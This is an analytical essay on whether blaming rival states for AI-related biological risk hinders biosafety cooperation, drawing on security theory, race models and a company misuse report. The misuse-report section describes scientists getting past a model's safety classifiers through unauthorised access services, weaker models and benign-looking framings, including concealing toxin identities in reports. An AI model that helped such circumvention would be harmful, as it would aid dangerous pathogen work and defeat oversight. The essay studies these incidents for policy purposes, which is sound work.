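# Does blaming rival states for AI-related biological risks hinder international cooperation on biosafety?

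## The claim and the background needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help biologists read the literature, plan experiments and design new molecules, and they could also help someone turn a germ or a toxin into a weapon. Governments, AI companies and news outlets often say this danger comes from rival states, which in American debate means mainly China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A geopolitical framing presents a risk mainly in terms of which state is to blame or will gain, rather than how the harm could happen. Critics think this framing hinders scientific and diplomatic work that would make every country safer. Defenders reply that the accusations are often accurate and that some cooperation is dangerous.

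Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense whose responsibilities included biological defence, made the defenders' case in September 2026. He said that Russia, China and North Korea "continue to develop prohibited biological weapons", and that this made it imperative to deny their researchers access to the most capable AI models. Dustin Volz reported the remark in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Weber had just reviewed *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes scientists whose use of the models could have supported weapons work.

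Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, had instead urged the US and Chinese governments to act together on biological risks they share. She did so in *NTI CEO Christine Wormuth on Opportunities to Strengthen Security Through Cooperation*, written that spring before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. She wanted the two governments to promote mandatory synthesis screening, which would require suppliers to check orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before making or shipping anything. She also wanted them to share good practice in testing AI models for biological risk.

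A government can restrict a rival's access to AI and still cooperate with it on biosafety. It could, for example, keep its best models away from Chinese laboratories and agree with Beijing that every DNA supplier must check its customers. The two aims do conflict over testing, because the results of a good test of how much a model could help someone make a weapon would also give a rival a fair idea of what the model can do.

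### Three claims that people run together

The claim that blaming rivals hinders cooperation can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The accuracy claim is that attributions to rival states overstate the risk or misplace it. An attribution is a claim that a particular state, institution or group is behind an act or a risk. It can misplace the risk without overstating it. For example, a state might have exactly the weapons programme its accusers describe, even if the next severe outbreak is more likely to start on a farm. Accusations that fail under proper investigation would support the accuracy claim, as would good evidence that most of the danger lies elsewhere. Opened archives, defectors' accounts or inspections that confirm a programme would count against it.

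The public evidence is thin. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) records a workshop that the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory held in March 2026, where participants treated a threat as capability plus intent. Drawing on published US government assessments, they concluded that the four states usually named, Russia, North Korea, Iran and China, could almost certainly make biological weapons if they chose to. They thought that Russia and North Korea probably hold significant stockpiles and that Iran probably holds none, but they could not tell whether China does. They were even less certain about intent, though North Korea was partly an exception, and some doubted the assessments themselves because so little public evidence corroborates them. These findings support Weber's sentence better for Russia and North Korea than for China, though having a stockpile is not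 the same as running a development programme. Records of who uses which AI tool will not resolve the uncertainty about intent. Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy at NTI, argued in its *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) that the use of a tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent.

The visibility claim is that the framing keeps existing joint work out of public view. One example of such work is the World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024). Its advisers included scientists from VECTOR, Russia's state centre for virology, and China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention. An official from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sat on the editorial committee, and the US Defense Department's Defense Threat Reduction Agency gave financial support. Few people have heard of this collaboration, but that is weak evidence for the claim, because few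 people have heard of any laboratory manual. Stronger evidence would show that reporters and officials overlook joint work with rivals more often than similar work with allies, or that they leave it out of stories where it is clearly relevant.

The causal claim is that the framing reduces joint work. This claim matters most for policy and is by far the hardest to test, because it compares the actual world with one in which nobody made the accusations. Suppose that American and Chinese virologists publish half as many papers together five years after officials start to call China a biological threat. The accusations may have scared them off, but a travel ban or a cut in grants could have had the same effect. Or Chinese secrecy may have led the officials to complain and the virologists to give up, in which case the accusations had no effect. A researcher would want to compare the decline with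 changes over the same years in joint work in fields that nobody calls dangerous, or between China and countries whose governments spoke more mildly. If joint work fell no faster in virology than in astronomy, that would be evidence against the causal claim.

American funding rules make it harder to isolate the effect of blaming rival states on scientific cooperation. The administration released new limits on biological research on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding life-science research in a "country of concern", or research abroad by an institution or individual of concern. Agencies may still fund work that uses computers alone to design new biological agents, unless an entity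 of concern takes part. A virologist who depends on federal grants has to drop such a partner whatever she thinks of China, so the rule could explain a later fall in joint work that might otherwise be attributed to blame. But years of accusation may have helped to produce the rule, so anyone who tests the causal claim has to decide whether to count effects that pass through legislation and policy.

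Some losses of cooperation have little to do with rivals. Buchanan and colleagues also recorded that the United States had withdrawn from the World Health Organization and stood down several of its own biosecurity institutions, which reduces its cooperation with friends as well. There may also have been little cooperation with rivals to lose. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) argued that agreements need a shared sense of threat, like the one the Cuban Missile Crisis gave Washington and Moscow, and that China and Russia seem unwilling to engage in serious talks about AI's risks. He suspects that China might negotiate mainly to slow American progress. Analysts who spoke to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, before the May summit were a little more hopeful. They described AI-assisted bioweapons as a worry that Xi and Trump share (*AI rivalry overshadows push for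 guardrails at Xi Trump talks*, 2026).

### Safety, security and research with two uses

Biosafety covers the measures that prevent accidental infection or release when people work with organisms and toxins. A cabinet that draws air away from a technician's face is a biosafety measure. Biosecurity covers the measures that prevent theft, misuse or deliberate release of organisms, toxins and the knowledge to make them: a lock on the freezer, a stock list, a background check on whoever holds the key. (The World Health Organization draws the line slightly differently and puts accidental loss of material under biosecurity.)

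The distinction matters for cooperation because biosecurity practice can be riskier to share than biosafety practice. A laboratory reveals little sensitive information by teaching a rival how to ventilate a room, but it may reveal a lot by explaining how its screening software recognises a dangerous order, because the explanation would also help someone get such an order past the software. Success in sharing biosafety practice therefore does not guarantee success in sharing biosecurity practice, and most of the argument about AI and rival states concerns biosecurity.

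Dual-use research produces results that can serve medicine or defence but can also be used to cause harm. For example, a study of how a virus escapes the immune system helps people design vaccines, but it could also help someone defeat them. Equipment can be dual-use too. Lewis recalls that earlier efforts to control biological weapons even considered restricting breweries, since brewing equipment can also produce weapons.

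Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger biological property. Much of it is uncontroversial, such as engineering bacteria to make human insulin. The controversy concerns work such as making an animal virus spread more easily between mammals, which scientists may do to learn which natural changes to watch for. The US policy of July 2026 bans federal funding only for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The ban covers only projects that could cause significant harm to society and that seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, including easier spread and resistance to treatment. The policy still permits work on medical countermeasures, which are vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests for use against dangerous pathogens or toxins.

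### Four sources of harm

A biological disaster can begin with a natural outbreak, an accident, an attack by a non-state group or a state weapons programme. How countries can usefully cooperate depends heavily on the cause.

Cooperation on natural outbreaks means giving early warning and sharing samples and data. The Livermore participants expected more pandemics and thought the natural risk was growing as people push further into wild animals' habitats. A prompt warning helps nearly everyone, but the country that gives it may lose trade and visitors in the short run.

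Countries can reduce the risk of accidents by adopting common laboratory standards and reporting honestly what went wrong. Every country has an interest in its neighbours' standards because an escaped pathogen can spread across borders. But a government that has had an accident has a reason to keep quiet, especially if a rival is likely to treat the admission as proof of something worse. If blame reduces cooperation at all, it plausibly does so in accident reporting.

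Rival governments' interests overlap most on preventing attacks by terrorists or other non-state groups. A buyer turned away by a careful DNA supplier can try a careless one abroad, so how well each country's screening works depends partly on screening elsewhere. Non-state misuse is therefore the main subject of the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity* (2026), which NTI issued with CACDA, a Chinese arms control association. The Livermore participants, however, judged the terrorist threat to be low. Groups with political aims want attacks that people notice at once and can trace to them, which is difficult with disease. Apocalyptic groups might not care, but they are few and small, and one participant counted only one successful attack among them, by the Rajneeshee group in Oregon in 1984. Rivals may thus find it easiest to cooperate on a comparatively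 modest danger. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* (2026), expects this danger to grow because anyone can download and modify an open AI model without supervision.

Much of this is reversed when the risk comes from a state weapons programme. Training, samples and methods that improve a partner's public health laboratory might also improve its weapons laboratory, and outsiders struggle to tell defensive research from offensive. The useful forms of cooperation are arms control measures, such as declarations, visits and agreed ways to raise a suspicion. Enforcing a ban requires naming the state that broke it, so an accusation may be central to the response, although it would be a distraction during a natural outbreak.

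The four can look alike at the start. The Livermore participants noted that an attacker is widely expected to use a biological agent covertly. The first patients in such an attack might look like those in any other outbreak. Governments will be tempted to blame someone at this early stage, when they know the least.

### What AI changes

Two kinds of AI system matter for biology. General chatbots, which learn mostly from text, can explain a paper, help to plan an experiment and suggest why it failed. Specialised design tools learn from biological data and propose new molecules, such as proteins with a desired property. More than 50 experts discussed both at a meeting in Washington in June 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises their view that chatbots can make biological work easier for people with little expertise, while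 design tools may extend what experts can do. Roughly speaking, the first effect matters most for non-state attacks and the second for state programmes. AI agents, which carry out many steps in a row without a person directing each one, make that division less clear and add a risk of accidents. The AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), whose signatories include scientists at Harvard and at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that agents might pursue scientific goals in unexpected ways that unintentionally raise biological risk.

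The benefits come from the same abilities. A tool that proposes proteins to bind a target in the human body can be used to find drugs, and the forum's signatories also expected AI to speed up vaccine development and the detection of new outbreaks. In August 2026 news spread that American researchers had used AI to design new viruses that attack only bacteria and might one day treat infections. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) took the work as a reason to build layered defences while there is still time. Lewis responded more calmly. He accepts that AI makes more sophisticated weapons easier to design, but says that they remain unpredictable, hard to deliver and likely to infect the attacker.

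It is difficult to measure how much AI adds in practice. Laboratory work depends on unwritten, hands-on skill, and tests of models go out of date quickly. One expert at the Washington meeting pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. The Federation of American Scientists warned against assuming that impressive answers show real capability or that present bottlenecks will last. Weber's proposal is also limited, because Chinese scientists who lost access to American models would still have a strong research base at home. Wormuth describes the United States and China as the world's leaders in AI-enabled biological research.

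### The treaty and the health agency

Two international institutions matter most. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a 1972 treaty in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspection system, and the Livermore participants thought it had proved incapable of dealing with suspicions about its most powerful members. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, publishes laboratory guidance and oversees the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report outbreaks that could cross borders. Goldsmith fears that without American leadership and money the WHO will be poorly prepared to monitor new outbreaks or press governments for data. In *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy* (2026), the German Marshall Fund called the treaty and the regulations indispensable but acknowledged that the technology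 is moving faster than anyone can draft rules. Neither institution can send inspectors into a laboratory against a government's will. The UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism for investigating the alleged use of biological weapons, but it does not cover a hidden programme whose weapons have not been used. When one state accuses another of running such a programme, no international body has the power to find out whether the accusation is true.

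## Theories of why naming a rival could reduce cooperation, and why it might not

When nobody can check an accusation, its effects depend on how people in the accusing and accused countries react to it.

### How an issue becomes a security threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School of security studies, argued that by talking about an issue in a certain way, people can make it count as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. They called this process securitization. In *‘Securitization’ revisited* (2016), Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka trace how later scholars used and criticised the idea.

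Securitization starts when a speaker, often a minister or a security official, says that something threatens the survival of whatever the audience values. If the audience accepts the claim, those in charge can take steps that they could not have justified in ordinary politics, such as bans, secrecy or emergency spending. If the audience rejects it, the speech is only an attempt at securitization.

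Which measures seem obvious depends heavily on what the speaker names as the threat. If a health minister says that engineered viruses could kill millions, the obvious measures are vaccine stockpiles, better surveillance and perhaps a treaty. If a defence minister says that China could kill millions with engineered viruses, the obvious measures restrict contact with China. The virus may be the same, but the defence minister has presented a potential partner as the threat. An accurate warning of this kind can lead to the closure of a joint laboratory as easily as a false one.

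Lakshmy Ramakrishnan of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, applied the theory to biotechnology in a 2026 commentary for ORF Middle East. Governments that once saw biotechnology as a tool of development now call it a strategic asset and have taken exceptional measures. One is the Biosecure Act, which President Trump signed in December 2025. It provides for a list of risky companies, such as those linked to the Chinese military. Ramakrishnan warns that such measures can restrict data-sharing in health emergencies, take money from new vaccine platforms and push experiments into places with less oversight. The commentary documents the restrictions much better than these consequences, which remain possibilities.

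Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out that the theory's founders also said little about which audience has to be convinced or how an observer could tell. In 2003, for example, Tony Blair failed to win British public support for invading Iraq but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough. For AI and biology, the audience that matters may be smaller still, perhaps a congressional committee or the senior staff of a funding agency, in which case opinion polls would reveal little about it.

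Some scholars avoid this problem by treating a policy change as evidence that the audience has accepted the threat. This reasoning is circular if the policy is what they want to explain. The American funding limits of July 2026 exclude partners in countries of concern, but that alone doesn't show that officials adopted the limits because they believed accusations about weapons. Commercial rivalry might have been a sufficient reason. A researcher would need memos, hearings or interviews to determine which motive was at work.

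### Suspicion that feeds itself

Securitization is mostly about audiences at home, while *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is about the government on the other side. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade.

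Jervis started from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others does better to chase the rabbit. If he voices his doubts, the others will worry that he is about to leave and become more likely to leave themselves, which makes his doubts reasonable. This is the simplest reason to think that an accusation can reduce cooperation even without a ban or sanction.

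A hypothetical example shows how blaming a rival could reduce cooperation. Two countries must each decide whether to report outbreaks promptly. If both report, each gains 10. A country that reports alone loses trade, learns nothing from its neighbour and gains 0. A country that keeps quiet gains 6 whatever the other does. Reporting is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the other country will report is above 60%. A government that puts the chance at 70% will report, since it expects 7 rather than 6. If an accusation makes it think the other country is about to stop cooperating, and its estimate drops to 50%, it will keep quiet even though its interests haven't changed.

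But the effect of a 20-point drop depends on the starting point. A drop from 95% would not change the decision, and neither would a drop from 40%, because that government would not have reported anyway. If trust between Washington and Beijing is already very low, more blame may do little further damage.

The security dilemma is severe in biology because so much of the research and equipment is dual-use, which makes defence hard to tell from offence. Ramakrishnan calls this low distinguishability and adds that close ties between civilian and military laboratories, as in China, make the problem worse. A country that expands its biodefence after hearing about a rival's programme may therefore confirm the rival's fears.

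Misperception makes this worse. According to Jervis, leaders fail to see that their own defensive steps frighten others, and they wrongly assume that others know these steps are defensive. They then conclude that only a state with aggressive plans could object. When senators questioned Secretary of State Dean Acheson about the NATO treaty in 1949, he said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". American and Chinese officials could treat each other's denials of weapons work the same way, in which case no answer from the accused would count as evidence of innocence.

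In an article published by NTI in September 2026, Nathan Paxton applies this reasoning to AI. Paxton argues that a state's interest in biological weapons depends on its larger goals, such as security, prestige or regime survival, so it can change when the strategic situation changes. Americans as different as Senator Ted Cruz and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, want the United States to keep its lead in AI and to keep China from sharing the gains. Meanwhile, prominent people put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 to 25 percent. A Chinese leader who hears both messages may see exclusion from those gains as a threat, even if Washington tries to reassure him. Suspicion in one area of rivalry also tends to spread to others, so China might revise its view of US intentions regarding biological weapons.

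Paxton's account is a conjecture about Chinese beliefs. Only Chinese statements, military writings or budgets that connect American AI policy with American biological intentions could confirm it. It also doesn't fully support the critics of blame. The harm it describes comes from the lock-out and from talk of AI supremacy, so the United States could still cause that harm if it stopped making biological accusations against China. By the same reasoning, Andrew Weber's proposal to deny Chinese researchers the best models would cause it even if everything Weber says about Chinese weapons is true.

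### A race in which hostility costs safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI and represents the hostility between them as a number. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

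Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and that nobody knows how capable anyone is, even themselves. In equilibrium all of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team consider cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain from the cut is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

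s = µ/(en) if µ is less than en, and s = 1 otherwise.

With two teams, µ = 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, each team chooses s = 0.5/(0.5 × 2) = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity doubles to 1, each chooses s = 0.5/(1 × 2) = 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. The teams' skills and the technology are the same in both cases. The table adds a lower level of enmity and the risk when both teams know both capabilities, which the paper calculates with a separate formula.

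| Enmity e | Safety s, capabilities unknown | Risk of disaster, capabilities unknown | Risk of disaster, capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 75% | 83% |

Both teams lose from this. At enmity 0.5, with capabilities unknown, each team's expected payoff is 0.375, compared with 0.75 if both kept to total safety. But each would gain by cheating a little on a mutual promise of total safety, so a promise that nobody can check won't hold.

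The last column of the table shows that openness between rivals can increase the danger. Knowledge of capabilities makes the race riskier at every level of enmity, because a leader with a close follower has a strong reason to cut corners. Shared testing of AI models for biological risk would provide some of that knowledge, but it could still be worthwhile if working together also reduced enmity. For example, moving from enmity 0.5 with capabilities unknown to enmity 0.25 with capabilities known lowers the risk from 50% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects to reduce enmity.

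They also list refinements they left out of the model. Capabilities could be partly known, teams could dislike some rivals more than others, safety levels could be uncertain, and the race could unfold over time rather than jump to its equilibrium. The model also excludes enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

For the question of blame, the bigger gap is that the model takes enmity, e, as given. It doesn't connect enmity to speeches, so anyone who uses it to argue against accusations has to show separately that accusations raise e. High enmity can also be reasonable, because a rival's neighbours have good reason to dread its success if it would use a breakthrough to coerce them. The model also applies only to a race for one prize in which precautions slow the competitors. That may describe the development of the most powerful AI, but not a laboratory repairing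 its air filters or a DNA supplier checking its customers.

### The laxest supplier sets the level of protection

Suppose that DNA suppliers in one country catch 95% of dangerous orders and suppliers in another catch 50%. A buyer with bad intentions who can order from either country will choose the second, where his chance of being caught is 50%. Raising the first country's rate to 99% would not change his chance of success, but raising the second country's rate to 80% would cut it from 50% to 20%.

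A buyer is more likely to succeed if they can try another supplier after one lax supplier refuses their order. If the two suppliers catch orders independently and don't share information, at least one of two attempts will succeed 75% of the time.

Screening is therefore a weakest-link problem, in which protection depends on the worst performer. According to a 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and American rules alone would reduce the risk without eliminating it. Those rules would stop buyers who can't easily order from abroad. For the rest, Americans depend on how carefully Chinese suppliers check their orders, and would do so even if every accusation against the Chinese military were true. This reasoning applies only to terrorists and other private buyers, however, because a state weapons programme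 can make its own DNA.

ChinaTalk also distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. Contingent cooperation makes sense for one side only if the other complies. Arms limits are the usual example, since a state that disarms while its rival cheats ends up weaker. In what the article calls demonstrated cooperation, each side takes steps it has its own reasons to take and shows the other that it has done so. Neither government wants the next pandemic to start in its own territory, so each has a reason to make its suppliers check orders whatever the other does.

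Blame should do more harm to contingent cooperation than to measures a state takes for its own protection, because blame changes what each side expects of the other. A Chinese government that screens orders to protect Chinese cities has no obvious reason to stop because an American senator has insulted it. ChinaTalk therefore advises against starting with the Biological Weapons Convention or the World Health Organization, where old disputes over cheating and inspection would complicate screening. The two governments could begin with a minimal common standard and report how many orders their suppliers screen. Jervis recommended a similar approach to arms agreements, in which a large deal is broken into small ones so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word and loses little if it hasn't.

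Parallel action is not enough to catch a buyer who splits a dangerous sequence into fragments and orders them from different companies in different countries. The suppliers or their governments would have to tell each other about suspicious orders, and each would have to trust the others with the information, which makes this a case of contingent cooperation.

Even if both governments have their own reasons to require screening, neither had done so when the article appeared. The article attributes American inaction mainly to neglect and gives little weight to distrust of China. It says the administration scrapped the previous framework, promised a better one and lost interest. Fear of China may even help bring about screening, one of the safeguards that supporters of cooperation want most. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a US Senate bill, would require American suppliers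 to screen their orders, and Ramakrishnan counts it as an example of securitization, partly because of its concern about losing leadership to foreign adversaries.

### Why fear of a rival might help

Tone has only a small role in James Lewis's theory of how states reach agreement. The parties must share a sense of threat, all agree that the threat needs to be dealt with, and not be too numerous. Lewis notes that China has expressed concern about the weaponization of AI but seems to believe that it can manage the risk without pausing development. He would keep the talks out of the United Nations and wouldn't let companies or campaigners take part as equals of states.

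On this view, rivals can cooperate without polite language if they fear the same danger. The American and Soviet leaders who signed the Cold War arms agreements had called each other enemies for years, but they agreed because both feared the same war. Critics of blame are therefore focusing on the wrong factor, and a softer American tone would achieve little as long as Beijing doesn't feel endangered itself.

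But it does matter whether the two sides fear the same thing. Americans and Chinese share the danger that AI could help someone start a plague that kills people in both countries. If Americans warn instead that China could use AI to start a plague, they describe a danger that they fear but that Chinese leaders, if they have no such plan, will regard as slander. That warning could still lead to an agreement if each side feared both the other's weapons and its own losses in a war, as in the nuclear case. Biological weapons, which are harder to use, inspire less of that fear.

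Some of the shared fear may already exist. Before the May 2026 summit, Michael Jinghan Zeng, a professor at City University of Hong Kong, told The Standard that there was "a kind of shared concern" about where the AI arms race might lead, and other experts wanted a hotline for AI crises. But Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected Trump and Xi to agree on little when they met again in Washington that September.

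Fear of an enemy can also persuade legislators to fund programs. Both American parties have long invoked threats, and sometimes inflated them, to win support, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). President Truman and Dean Acheson did so to obtain money for Greece and Türkiye, and then for rebuilding Europe under the Marshall Plan. The same talk of a global communist threat fed the Red Scare, which ruined lives across the country and reached members of Truman's own administration. The Marshall Plan was an enormous cooperative effort, but it was with allies and against the Soviet Union. This suggests that blaming China could help fund joint biosafety work with Japan or Britain, but it gives much less reason to expect more joint work with China.

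Jervis recognised that staying silent about a rival can also be dangerous. British leaders in the 1930s, who believed that misunderstandings had helped to cause the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. They mistakenly thought he was caught in a security dilemma. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises two models from Jervis's 1976 book that describe the risks of confronting and of accommodating a rival. In the spiral model, threats and punishment frighten or anger a state and make it behave worse, whereas in the deterrence model, concessions make it behave worse because it takes them for weakness and demands more.

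Which model applies depends mainly on the other state. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because it is only testing whether others have recognised this. Conciliation may be safer with a state that sincerely believes it is the injured party, even if it is wrong. It also matters whether a concession adds to the other side's power, as training in how to grow and stabilise a pathogen might.

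If a state runs a hidden weapons programme and knows that others suspect it, but they keep quiet to protect joint laboratory work, it learns that it can continue the programme without consequences. If the state has no such programme, an accusation gives it a reason to hide its defensive work and perhaps to expand it. There is so little public evidence about China's weapons or intentions that nobody can be confident which case applies to it. The answer may well be different for Russia.

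### What joint work can give away

Defenders of restrictions can also base their case on what a partner might gain from cooperation, rather than on tone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that support this argument. Joint safety research can advance what AI can do everywhere, including harmful things. It can help a rival catch up with the leader. It can expose secrets from other fields, such as the defences of a power grid or knowledge about biological weapons. It can also give a partner with bad intentions a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

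They then applied the list to four areas of work. Research on verification, meaning ways to confirm what someone claims about an AI system, did relatively well because the parties can limit it to confirming things they already know. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. But a partner could build a secret flaw into a verification tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. Shared protocols and standards also did well, since they mostly record common knowledge.

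Cooperating on shared infrastructure and joint evaluations looked harder. Computers bought for safety research can also be used for other work. In evaluations, a good tester has to draw out a model's best performance, and the methods for doing so also improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to think step by step made it much better at many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their systems. A precise test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure their progress. Bucknall and colleagues name evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as work that could leak sensitive information to a partner.

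The list concerns AI safety, but it also applies quite easily to biology. A common standard for reporting laboratory accidents resembles the protocols on the list and reveals little. A joint test of whether a chatbot can help someone culture a dangerous virus has most of the problems of the evaluations. The risk depends heavily on the task, so excluding a partner from everything is a crude way to manage it. Researchers also can't assume that work is harmless just because it is called safety research.

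The same paper contains some evidence that joint science can continue despite rivalry. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and it kept that position in the later years with complete data, while the American and Chinese governments cooperated very little on AI. Scientists often choose collaborators for their expertise and may pay limited attention to what officials say. AI safety may also have been too obscure in those years for officials to worry about, unlike virology since COVID-19.

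### Where the predictions differ

A fall in joint work after an accusation is consistent with almost all of these theories, so it can't show which is right. The kinds of projects that end are better evidence. If governments are only being careful about what they give away, they would probably end joint model tests and pathogen engineering but keep cooperating on accident reporting and ventilation advice. If blame itself reduces cooperation, the harmless projects would probably end too, because people would object to the partner without looking closely at the subject.

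The spiral and deterrence models also differ on the order of events. In the spiral model, the accused state becomes more secretive after the accusation and starts to open up again when its accuser reassures it. In the deterrence model, the secrecy came first, and the state opens up only when secrecy begins to harm its interests. In the stag hunt model, accusations should have the largest effect on countries that were barely willing to cooperate before, and very little effect on close friends or settled enemies.

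Lewis and the race model differ on what would follow a serious scare. Suppose a terrorist group nearly released a virus it had designed with AI. Both governments would then have the shared threat that Lewis requires, and he would expect serious talks if they also agreed to act on it. But if each government took the episode mainly as proof of what the other could do with the same tools, enmity would rise, and under the race model both would cut precautions to get ahead.

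Blame should also harm contingent agreements sooner than parallel measures. If China tightened the checks on its DNA suppliers in a year of bitter accusations, that would be consistent with all of these theories. It would be much harder to explain if Beijing dropped a measure that protects its own population just because Washington had asked for the measure.

Paxton's conjecture makes the most specific prediction, which is that Chinese officials and military writers will express new doubts about American biological intentions after Washington tightens access to its AI models, even in years when American officials hardly mention Chinese biology.

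## Reports and model tests that link biological risk to rival states

Two different accusations link rival states to biological risk from AI. One is that their scientists use American models for research that could lead to weapons. The other is that Chinese models give dangerous help to anyone who asks, in any country. Each accusation needs its own evidence, and a policy that addresses one may do nothing about the other.

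### Five cases from one company

Most of the public evidence for the first accusation comes from the misuse report that Anthropic published on 10 September 2026. Anthropic believes no private company had published this kind of evidence about its own products before. The report describes five biological cases, which Anthropic chose as illustrations, not as a representative sample.

The first began in May 2026, when a safety classifier, a program that screens requests to Claude for danger, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, and were interested in how easily it spreads and how it escapes immunity. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found an unauthorised service through which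 dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists at civilian or military institutions, were using American models.

In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning a study of how bird flu adapts to mammals. Related viruses have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently from person to person, so a version that did would be extremely dangerous. The plan was at a very early stage, but Anthropic thought the research group probably had the viruses. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher had used only the weakest ones, and the company judged that their help was mostly clerical.

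In the third case, a customer of another unauthorised service used Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The application was for a state-associated laboratory that wanted to study orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The project aimed to find out which viral genes disable a particular immune defence, and to confirm that a virus without such a gene is weaker. The classifier let the application through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to strengthen it.

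The last two cases concerned toxins. One researcher, working in a state-supported programme, built a catalogue of molecules from animal venoms and a tool for improving them. The stated goal was new painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the molecules act on targets linked to paralysis. The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed it mainly to keep novices away from known weapons.

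Anthropic banned the accounts involved, with mixed results. In the chikungunya case, the operator of the service regained access within days, and Anthropic later saw people using Claude to edit research from the same project. It inferred that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, along with many scientific details. It described the people involved as working scientists, did not claim that they intended harm, and worried that naming them or their laboratories could put them in danger. The same report did name countries when it covered conventional weapons work, placing three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

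This lack of detail limits what anyone can conclude about a particular rival. Gounder (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic blocks Claude in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among other places. Readers can guess at a short list of countries, but they cannot tell whether the five cases came from one country or several, so anyone who cites the cases as evidence about China is speculating.

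### What made the work look suspicious

Anthropic relied on what the scientists wanted to do, where they worked and how they hid. These signs differ a good deal in strength.

The work itself is a reasonable ground for concern in the two cases about making viruses more dangerous. Under Washington's funding policy of July 2026, easier spread is one of the outcomes that can make gain-of-function research too dangerous to support. But that policy concerns a project's hazard, whatever its motive. An American university that proposed the same chikungunya study might lose its grant, but few people would conclude that it was building a weapon. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that all the pathogens in the report occur naturally somewhere in the world and threaten public health now, so studying them is not suspicious in itself.

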